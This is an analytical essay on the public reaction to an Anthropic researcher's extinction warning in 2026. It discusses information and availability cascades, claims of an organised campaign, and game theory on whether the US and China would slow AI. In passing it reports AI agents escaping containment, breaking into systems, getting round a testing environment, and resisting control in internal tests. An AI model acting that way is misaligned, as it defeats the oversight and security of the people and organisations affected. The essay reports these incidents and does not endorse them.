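Much of the fear was already public. Amodei had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023 and, as Axios pointed out that week, had said in 2025 there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". People who followed AI closely would have learned little from Hubinger's figure except that he and Amodei, his boss, agreed.

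The softening that Coxon described may be mostly a matter of tone and emphasis. In response to the controversy, for example, an Anthropic spokesperson said that AI would bring "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks", and that the company built models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Hubinger, the head of alignment, had just written that AI could kill everyone and that the company wasn't clearly on track to prevent it. Both statements can be true, and a company doesn't have a private opinion the way a person does. Still, someone who read only the spokesperson's words would badly underestimate how worried Hubinger was.

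Fear of ridicule is only one possible reason for careful language. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, so its executives also had to think about investors, lawyers and regulators.

Some critics suspected that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful. In response, Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence about the people he described.

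Pressure within a company could also push employees towards alarm. Marks's observation about senior staff could mean that people become more worried as they learn more, but it would also hold if Anthropic attracted and promoted people who were already worried, or if ambitious employees learned to sound like their managers. Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, so the two companies may have had different ideas of what a sensible employee believes. An anonymous survey that asked staff for their own estimates and their guesses about colleagues' estimates could distinguish between these explanations.

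At most, the September statements show that several well-placed people at one company were more frightened than its press statements suggested. Kuran's model also predicts that once hiding a view becomes less worthwhile, people will reveal it in quick succession. This happened to some extent when two members of OpenAI's safety staff followed the Anthropic researchers in saying, in a personal capacity, that the labs should slow down. But many of their colleagues had signed something similar six weeks earlier.

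### The warnings that travelled less far

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all employees of companies that build the most advanced models. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. Coxon signed, as did Amodei, Pachocki and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that Sam Altman told journalists OpenAI researchers had helped shape the letter.

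The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the development of AI that automates AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. An engineer who thought extinction very unlikely could still sign as a precaution. The letter therefore made it common knowledge inside the industry that many people, including some of the bosses, wanted the ability to slow down, but it was weaker evidence of how frightened they were.

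Some employees of AI companies were already using open letters to create common knowledge. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had signed one urging limits on military AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes them as saying that the government's attempt to divide the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand."

The July letter may have made it easier to support Coxon. An Anthropic researcher who backed him in September knew that the chief executive had already signed a public request for tools to slow AI down. In Granovetter's terms, more than a thousand people had acted before the researcher, although they had taken a milder step.

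Two earlier resignations got much less attention. Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, and his warning that the world was in peril drew about 1 million views. Lichtenberg (2026) collected these figures in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* and noted that people more senior than Coxon had been saying much the same thing since 2023.

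But the messages differed. Leike complained about one company's priorities. Sharma's letter was vague, and Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* quotes him as saying that the peril came "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from a series of connected crises. Coxon wrote plainly that the people building AI thought it could kill everyone soon. A stranger could understand that in a few seconds and repeat it to a friend, which Nate Soares would say is why it worked.

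The post also had about 28 times as many views as Leike's and 169 times as many as Sharma's. Differences that large are hard to attribute to wording alone. They look more like the results in Salganik's music markets, where songs of similar quality differed widely in popularity because of who happened to choose first.

### How a thousand people can copy two

An information cascade is a chain in which people set aside their own judgement because earlier choices seem to be better evidence. Suppose people on a social network decide, one after another, whether to repeat a claim. None of them cares about fitting in, and each will repeat the claim only if it seems more likely to be true than false. Each person initially thinks the claim is equally likely to be true or false, and has one private clue that is right two times out of three.

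The first person, Ana, has only her own clue, so she follows it. Ben sees what Ana did and can work out what her clue was. If his clue agrees with hers, he does the same. If it disagrees, the two clues cancel out, and we can assume he follows his own.

Suppose Ana and Ben both repeat the claim, but Carla's clue suggests that it is false. A clue in favour doubles the odds that the claim is true, and a clue against halves them, so Carla puts the odds at 2 × 2 × ½, or 2 to 1 in favour, and repeats the claim despite her own clue. Dev realises that Carla would have repeated it whatever her clue was, so he learns nothing from her. That leaves him with Ana's and Ben's clues plus his own, so he repeats the claim too, as does everyone after him, even the thousandth person, by the same reasoning.

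If the claim is false, Ana's and Ben's clues have a 1 in 9 chance of both being wrong and a 4 in 9 chance of both being right. Otherwise their choices cancel out, and Carla chooses as if she were first. In the long run, the crowd ends up believing a false claim one time in five and a true one four times in five.

A true claim is more likely to catch on than a false one because the early clues are more often right than wrong. But once a cascade has begun, a false claim spreads as easily as a true one, and an observer can't tell which it is by looking at the crowd. A thousand people repeating the claim provide only as much evidence as two clues, which puts the odds that it is true at 4 to 1. If they had compared all their clues first, they would have been almost certain of the right answer.

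This kind of agreement is also fragile. Suppose an investigator who is known to be right nine times out of ten announces that the claim is false. The odds shift from 4 to 1 in favour to 9 to 4 against. Even people whose own clues support the claim now put the odds at 9 to 8 against it, so they stop repeating it. One reliable person has reversed the opinion of a thousand because their agreement rested on so little evidence.

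The cascade also differs from the one Mowshowitz had in mind. In a preference cascade, people already believe the claim and are waiting until it is safe to say so. In an information cascade, they come to believe it because others seem to. Both could have happened in September, to different people. Hubinger and Marks knew from their own work what people at Anthropic thought, so their replies were evidence about the beliefs Coxon had described, but most of the people behind the 164,000 reposts had no such knowledge.

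Even the insiders' replies are better evidence of what insiders believe than of how dangerous AI is. Hubinger's figure of 10% is a personal judgement. He, Marks and Benton work for the same company and have presumably discussed the question for years, so their opinions shouldn't count as three independent pieces of evidence. A legislator who learned of those opinions had reason to become a little more worried about AI, but seeing millions of strangers react to them added hardly any reason to worry more.

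### Repetition as a reason to believe

Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a related process that they called an availability cascade. People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily it comes to mind. When someone voices a fear, others recall it more easily, so it seems more plausible and they mention it too. Each mention makes the danger seem more real to the next person.

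Kuran and Sunstein's version doesn't require anyone to reason carefully about other people's clues. It also allows for social pressure. Some people repeat the fear because their friends approve of taking it seriously, and some who doubt it keep quiet. Preference falsification can therefore help spread an alarm as well as suppress one.

Lichtenberg applied the idea of an availability cascade to Coxon and stressed that a cascade can amplify a sound warning or a mistaken one. The size of Coxon's audience therefore doesn't make him more credible than Sharma or Hinton. Lichtenberg also warned that a cascade can make agreement look far more widespread than it is. When the singer Sheryl Crow told her Instagram followers that AI could "eliminate us in order to continue", she made the danger more familiar to them without adding any evidence for it.

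People who picked up their concern in this way may lose it just as easily, because they have no arguments of their own to fall back on when a critic objects or news coverage shifts. Most Americans told pollsters that autumn they were uneasy about AI, but the polls couldn't distinguish people who had thought about the danger from people who had recently heard a lot about it. A mistaken alarm could still last a long time, because few people can check the danger for themselves the way they can judge a song by listening to it.

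### Escaped agents and electricity bills

Much about this case fits the rival explanation, that attention follows evidence. The summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were still in the news, and Coxon cited the attack on Hugging Face in his posts as a warning shot. The day after he resigned, Anthropic published a detailed report on its incidents. The company had scanned hundreds of millions of transcripts and found nothing else as severe, and it described its AI agent's behaviour as "misaligned" but narrow in scope.

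In the same fortnight, OpenAI told reporters that its latest model amounted to artificial general intelligence, and Altman warned G20 officials that some things would go very wrong in cybersecurity unless people acted urgently. Unlike Sharma's readers in February, someone who first heard about extinction from Coxon's post could connect it with recent alarming news.

The July letter provides a partial check on this explanation. It responded to the escape of OpenAI's models, its signatories were far more numerous and eminent than Coxon, and the evidence was nearly the same as in September, yet it drew far less public interest. The break-ins may have been necessary for the reaction to Coxon, but they weren't enough by themselves. The comparison is poor, though, because the letter made a dull request for governance tools while Coxon was a young man giving up his shares, and because OpenAI's leaders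 issued their warnings between the letter and his resignation.

Lichtenberg preferred another explanation, public anger about data centres. Several pollsters found that American opinion on them shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, 77% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity rates, and at least 71% in two other polls opposed a data centre in their area. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania had both moved to pause or restrict construction. Local opponents had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year.

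When Hinton left Google in 2023, hardly anyone had a grievance against data centres. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by the time Coxon spoke, electricity bills and the fear of losing jobs had made AI a central issue in the November midterm elections. A voter who already disliked AI companies had a reason to share a post that accused them of gambling with people's lives, even if she had never worried about extinction.

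This helps explain why the audience was so large and why politicians reacted so quickly. It also means that some of the attention wasn't about AI risk. It explains the scientists' statements less well, since electricity rates weren't the reason Hubinger and Marks said that AI could kill everyone. It also doesn't explain the difference between July and September, because opposition to data centres was already high when the letter came out.

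### The charge of an organised campaign

David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, thought the reaction was staged. He made the case on *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosts, and Ciel Voilé's *Coxon, lanceur d'alerte de l'IA ?* (2026) includes a long French transcript. The hosts argued that Coxon had brought no evidence, and that his account had almost no followers or earlier posts before it reached an enormous audience. The *Wall Street Journal* had published its story minutes before he posted, so somebody must have briefed the paper in advance.

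The hosts also named the people who had passed the message on within 15 minutes. Nathan Calvin works for Encode AI and Peter Wildeford for the AI Policy Network, both of which campaign for regulation. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, which forecasts dangerous AI. The hosts said all three groups had received money from Jaan Tallinn, who was also an early investor in Anthropic.

A sympathetic newsletter, amuse, gave some of the figures. A fund associated with Tallinn had recommended $516,000 for Encode AI in 2025 and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project. The newsletter also lists a third grant, to the AI Policy Institute, but doesn't explain how the institute is connected to Wildeford's employer. It quotes Sacks as saying "The ultimate target is open source", meaning that the rules these groups want would exclude AI models that anyone can download. Its author concedes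 that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone to post, and doesn't endorse Sacks's suggestion that Coxon may have joined Anthropic already planning to leave.

Sacks had interests of his own. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes him as a powerful outside adviser with direct access to the president. He had also endorsed an operation spending more than $100 million on the midterms to support Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who favoured tougher regulation.

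Later reporting supported part of the charge. On 9 September, Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on going public, and Coxon replied, "Not at all." The news site Pirate Wires then obtained an email from the same day in which a communications firm tried to book an interview for him. According to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), the firm works with MIRI and had also arranged interviews for Soares to coincide with Coxon's. Coxon told the *Washington Post* that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it, but that about ten people in a group chat had helped amplify it.

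That narrower denial may well be true, but the one he gave Baier is hard to reconcile with the email. Still, Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* notes that the investigation did not show that Coxon had made anything up. It adds that the firm does not serve only one side, since its clients have included Timnit Gebru, who has called talk of extinction a diversion. The AI researcher Goertzel (2026), in the more critical *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, similarly thought Coxon's fears were heartfelt and the publicity well orchestrated.

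Organisation matters in the example with Ana and Ben. If they had agreed in advance to repeat the claim regardless of their clues, everyone who thought they were independent would follow, and the whole crowd would be relying on no evidence. Kuran and Sunstein called activists who try to set off cascades "availability entrepreneurs". People overestimated how spontaneous the concern was if they saw Coxon's post spreading and assumed that the first to share it were strangers who had been struck by it.

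Organised promotion is a weaker explanation for the scale of the response. Safety groups also had strong reasons to promote Leike's resignation post in 2024 and Sharma's in February, but those posts reached a small fraction as many people. Van de Rijt's field experiments suggest that early help makes some difference but that more of it adds little. A few advocates and a group chat could have helped the post get started, but they can't easily account for its 790,000 likes.

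The charge also does not affect whether Coxon was right about what people at Anthropic believe. Chamath Palihapitiya, one of Sacks's co-hosts, suggested that the company could not disavow Hubinger because a substantial faction of its staff agreed with him. If so, Coxon had described his colleagues accurately, regardless of who booked his interviews.

The accusation could still affect what people thought others believed. A Republican legislator who heard that the alarm was a campaign by supporters of regulation had reason to think that fewer people were worried than it seemed, and that her own side would see anyone who joined in as a dupe. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, and a few days later Trump called fears of an AI catastrophe a "hoax" at the podcast's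 own conference. Basu wrote that people inside AI companies feared such warnings would come to seem like opposition to Trump. Althouse (2026), in *I'm real and these are my real beliefs*, was sceptical of Coxon but hated to see the issue "turn into a left/right face off", which reminded her of climate change. Grace had predicted that concern about AI would divide people this way.

### From attention to bills

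The attention continued into the autumn, some of it from officials. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, material for a podcast episode, Shapira collected news reports from the weeks around the start of October. Trump had met the heads of AI companies at the White House, where they made voluntary commitments. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers. Chris Painter of the research group METR had testified to the Senate about AI agents that had escaped or attacked other systems. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had withdrawn a planned second donation of $25 million to a political group that opposes strict regulation of AI.

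None of these steps clearly depended on Coxon. Painter's testimony concerned the incidents, and the trade commission was looking at consumers rather than extinction. The steps followed both Coxon's post and the break-ins. Even so, a president who had called the danger a hoax in September soon hosted a meeting about companies' responsibilities for their most advanced models, perhaps because he had become more worried or had noticed that voters were.

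In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

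That report is better evidence of a gap between private and public statements than Coxon's original claim, because it covers many people and a specific question. It also supports the rival explanation, because the employees were reacting to models they had seen misbehave, and anyone outside the companies who became more worried on reading about it was responding partly to news about AI. Employees who spoke to reporters anonymously may have been more afraid of breaking a confidentiality agreement than of ridicule.

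By early December, Congress had still not passed a law regulating the most advanced AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

The bills differ in how much they would require. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Democratic senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer and is still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties by acting in unintended ways. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI's capabilities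 grow. Most of its measures, however, would take 18 months to start.

These proposals go much further than the voluntary commitments at the White House, and Trahan had cited the resignations when she called on Congress to act. But a single legislator can introduce a bill and gain attention from it, even if she knows it will fail. Passing it takes majorities in both chambers and usually the president's signature.

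People who privately agreed about the danger still disagreed about what to do. Coxon had said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities. Amodei, who agreed with him about the danger, called in a 12 September essay for companies to pace their progress, but wrote that this did not mean halting training. In October a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked to the press. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, judged it similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker.

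## What Washington and Beijing believe about each other's concern

American politicians who oppose slowing AI down often give China as the reason. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he didn't know whether the government could pause AI, because Americans could end up enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI if China carried on. His answer depended on a second-order belief about whether China's leaders fear losing control of AI enough to stop as well.

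That belief matters only if the United States would want to slow down once it was sure that China would too. Two standard games from game theory show the difference between a government that would want to and one that wouldn't.

### Two games that differ in one respect

In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to slow AI development or race, and each would most prefer that both slow. Each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

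| Stag hunt | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US slows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| US races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If p is the chance that China slows, slowing is worth 4p to the United States, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. The United States should therefore slow if p is above two thirds and race if it is below. As in the hearing example, there are two stable outcomes. Either both countries slow or both race, depending on what each believes the other will do.

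In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would rather race alone than slow down together.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Slowing is now worth 3p and racing is worth 2 + 2p, which is higher for any probability p. Even if the United States were certain that China would slow, it would race, to get 4 instead of 3. Both governments therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed. Better information about each other's intentions doesn't change this outcome.

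The two tables differ only in that the values of racing alone and slowing together are swapped. Which table is right depends largely on what a government thinks it would gain by winning. Racing alone looks attractive to a government that expects the winner to command a superintelligent AI, but winning is worth much less to one that expects the AI to escape anyone's control. Evidence that AI is dangerous can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, as the rival explanation suggests.

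But two frightened governments could still race. Suppose both have the preferences in the first table, but each thinks there is only a 60% chance that the other does. A government with the preferences in the second table always races, so each can put the chance that the other slows at no more than 60%. That is below the two-thirds threshold, so both race, as each feared the other would.

### What American politicians say about China

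In the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States "will lose the race to China" if it rushes AI regulation through. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes both men. Their remarks, like Vance's in 2025, are consistent with either game, because slowing down while the rival races is the worst outcome in both tables. Even a politician who would welcome a joint slowdown could have said the same.

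President Trump came closer to describing a prisoner's dilemma. When a reporter asked him on 13 September 2026 about slowing the industry down, he replied that "whoever wins AI wins" (Common Dreams, *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, 2026). On 26 September, just after a summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). A leader who thinks this way would have little reason to stop even if he were sure that China would.

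Two months later Trump's tone had changed. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed any "globalist regulation" of super intelligence but also said "we have to be very careful" in managing its bad elements. He met Xi later that day. Back in Washington on 20 November, he said the technology "may be too super" and announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he didn't say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

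The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, a change he announced in September. His comment about a technology that may be too super therefore wasn't necessarily about AI far more capable than people.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. In the same interview, described in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead, and he saw no conflict between the two positions.

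Trump's beliefs about Xi may have contributed to the change, but he also faced other pressures. KJZZ reports that a series of technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and that voters from both parties had shown in the midterms that they opposed unlimited growth in data centres. There is also little public record of what Xi told him. After the September summit, Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the name "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. An American legislator who relied on Trump's account could therefore overestimate how much the two leaders agree.

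### Worried about control, opposed to slowing down

Chinese regulators had been writing about loss of control for two years by then. In a safety framework issued in September 2024, they wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI obtaining resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. In the 2025 version, they added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In July 2026, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traces this history and adds that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got round a British testing environment in August. Chinese officials therefore had evidence from a domestic model as well as from American ones.

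But the Chinese government has rejected calls to slow down. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that the government sees the idea as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. China's leaders could take this position and still fear AI, because a joint slowdown would keep China roughly as far behind as it is now. Suppose this lowers the value to China of slowing together from 4 to 2.5, while racing alone is still worth 3. China would then be in a prisoner's dilemma even if its leaders were as worried as the most worried Americans.

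The most prominent American proposal for slowing down, Dario Amodei's, encouraged this suspicion. Amodei asked companies to pace their progress, but he also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead over autocracies as possible so that there would be time to slow down. *China Daily* called the support of Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk for moderating development a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

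A remark by the Chinese foreign ministry on 14 September shows how easily each side can misjudge the other's concern. In CNA's translation, the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’* opens by saying that China had dismissed American warnings about AI's dangers. An American who saw only the headline would have concluded that Beijing didn't take those dangers seriously. Further down, Mint reports that the question was whether China's AI industry threatened the United States, and translates the key phrase as "threat narratives". Guo seems to have been objecting to the idea that China is dangerous, not that AI is. The next day he said countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" (Rediff's *Why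 China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026)).

Chinese officials also warn of AI dangers other than extinction. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay that September listing six principal risks from AI. One was a threat to the security of the country's political regime (Rao 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Much of Chen's concern was about foreigners using AI for disinformation, espionage and cyberattacks. Tighter state control of AI would address those fears even if nobody in Beijing expected AI to wipe out humanity.

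The same ambiguity affects an announcement by China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, on 3 November. Wang Ruomeng, an official there, said the government would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Developers would have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, while transition periods and supervised trials would make the rules easier to follow. Wang also asked countries to deepen their trust in one another, according to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* ("China fits AI with a 'safety valve'", 2026). These measures were still only planned, and Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a report on the same announcement, notes that China had no unified national law on AI.

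### The essay in *Qiushi*

On 16 November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay on the global governance of AI under the byline Qing Yuan. Most of 青原 (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, is about familiar problems, including deepfakes of politicians, automated attacks on water and electricity systems, autonomous weapons and poor countries' lack of computing power. But the essay also says, in a single sentence, that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion, and that this could threaten human survival.

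Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), which reports his judgement, cautions that readers could take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay doesn't call for slowing down. It adds that some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, to mean a burst of intelligence.

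The idea wasn't new in China, where an expert commentary on the cyberspace regulator's website had already explained the 2025 safety framework as a guard against threats to human survival. But a Party journal reaches officials who would never read a technical commentary, and those officials know that their colleagues read the journal too. This makes it a stronger public signal, in Morris and Shin's terms, even though it contains little new information about AI.

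There are at least three reasons an official text like this might appear, and they suggest different things about what Beijing believes.

The warning may be sincere. It is consistent with what Chinese regulators had written since 2024, and it came after a summer in which AI agents broke into companies' systems. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently.

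It may also be aimed at people inside China. The sociologist Massimo Introvigne, writing about an essay in another Party paper, says such pieces set a line for officials, academics and policymakers to follow (Introvigne (2026), in *“Magnifica Humanitas” and Xi Jinping’s Thought on AI*). A warning about survival could help justify the law the planning agency had promised two weeks earlier, or help restrain ambitious companies. Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs.

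The essay may instead have a diplomatic purpose. It came out three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Qing Yuan blames unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs, and praises the new AI cooperation organisation that China helped to create in Shanghai. This presents China as the responsible power and American restrictions as the obstacle.

The journal's later choices are slight evidence that the essay was more than preparation for the summit. On 27 November, after the summit, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) reprinted the part about dangers in Chinese on the journal's website, including the sentence on human survival but leaving out the complaint about export controls. That looks more like a message for readers at home, although the reprint linked to the complete essay.

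The three motives can also coexist. A government that feared AI would have good reason to warn its officials and to raise the subject before a summit. Even if Beijing's concern is sincere, it remains uncertain what Beijing would do. Qing Yuan suggests starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, because a full agreement is out of reach for now. That may be realistic, but it postpones cooperation on the danger to human survival.

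### Whether race talk creates the race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if no race is under way. Such talk can encourage developers to cut corners on safety, discourage cooperation and leave little time for public debate. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese national drive to reach superintelligence first, and that American claims of such a drive could help create one.

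This would be a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense, and the two games suggest two ways it could happen. Saying that China will never slow down lowers Americans' estimate of p. It also gives Beijing reason to think that the United States intends to race, which lowers China's estimate. If both estimates fall below two thirds, both countries race, even though each would have preferred to slow down together. Saying that whoever wins AI wins everything instead raises the apparent value of racing alone, which can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

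Something like the first process happened in September 2026, when Amodei proposed a slowdown that would preserve the American lead. Chinese officials and state media took the proposal as evidence that safety was a cover for containment, and rejected it. Americans who believed that China would never slow down could then cite the rejection as evidence, a pattern that resembles Merton's "reign of error".

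A well-known precedent is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range nuclear missiles. By the autumn of 1961 American intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union had a few dozen at most, but each country still built hundreds more over the next decade. The false belief was only one cause of the buildup, since Soviet leaders had their own reasons to build missiles, especially after they had to back down over Cuba in 1962.

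It is hard to show that talk has had the same effect on AI. If China starts a crash programme to build superintelligence, Ó hÉigeartaigh could say that American rhetoric provoked it, and a hawk could say that Beijing had planned it all along. Evidence of what Chinese leaders intended before the rhetoric intensified would help decide between these explanations, but very little of it is public. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously but don't yet think in terms of superintelligence. If so, American warnings in 2025 about a race to superintelligence were at least premature.

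### Real interests and the problem of checking

Rhetoric can explain only part of the competition. Both governments would want to be ahead even if no politician ever used the word "race" and neither misunderstood the other. AI is already useful for hacking, spying and choosing military targets, and a country with better AI would also expect to grow richer. Chen cited AI's use in the American and Israeli war with Iran as a sign of how fast warfare is changing.

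Either side would also be naive to rely on promises. In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose company Gladstone AI has advised the US government on AI risk, say they expect the two presidents to want to stop only after a disaster, such as a month-long power cut that affects 93 million people and kills two million. Even then, Jeremie Harris says, the United States would have to make sure that China had really stopped, and the technology to do that with confidence doesn't exist yet. He also thinks a formal treaty has no chance, because the Senate would have to ratify it.

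People who fear race talk can still support verification, because inspections can change the game. Suppose both countries are in the prisoner's dilemma, but inspectors would catch a country that raced while the other slowed, and a penalty would cut its payoff from 4 to 2. Slowing together, worth 3 to each, is now stable. Racing is worth 2 whatever the other side does, while slowing is worth 3p, where p is the probability that the other side slows. Each side should therefore slow if p is above two thirds, the same threshold as in the stag hunt. Both could still race out of suspicion, so in this example they need better beliefs about each other as well as verification.

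### What would show real concern

A government that wants to race has as much reason to sound worried as one that wants to stop. In the stag hunt, a government raises its payoff from 2 to 4 by persuading a racing rival to join it in slowing down. In the prisoner's dilemma, it makes the same gain by tricking its rival into slowing down while it races alone. A rival therefore can't tell the two kinds of government apart by their speeches and essays, however alarming they are.

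Better evidence of concern would come from steps that a worried government could take easily but a deceptive one could not. For example, admitting inspectors to data centres would cost a government some secrecy if it meant to slow down, but would force it to abandon any plan to cheat. Stopping a profitable training run in a way the other side could check would also be convincing, as would a law limiting a country's own leading companies. Reporting an embarrassing accident to a rival would be weaker but still useful evidence.

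Apparent restraint can have causes other than concern about AI. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of the best American chips still available to them. He thought they were trying to build their own chips, though the low orders might look like a loss of interest in racing. American chip controls, which the Commerce Department tightened on 16 November, reduce American companies' sales. But they slow down China rather than the United States, so Beijing has no reason to take them as a sign that Washington fears AI.

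By December 2026 neither government appeared to have made a sacrifice that the other could verify. Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models (Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*). The commitments that AI companies made at the White House in September were also voluntary (ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). China had safety frameworks and had promised a law. These measures could reduce accidents, but they did not commit either country to slow down if the other did.

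The agreements between the two governments were also modest. The Standard's *Guardrails for the machine age* mentions an earlier understanding that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. According to Bessent, the Shenzhen meeting extended this principle to major military operations. Outsiders would find it very hard to check whether a person had made a military decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation.

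The most practical result was the dialogue on AI risks that the two presidents set up in September, along with a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's summary of both. The channel could eventually provide some of the missing evidence about whether each government's concern is sincere. If an American or Chinese model escaped, its government could use the channel to warn the other before journalists found out. The warning would be embarrassing and might reveal something useful to a competitor, so a government that thought the danger was a hoax, or only a tool of diplomacy, would have little reason to send it.
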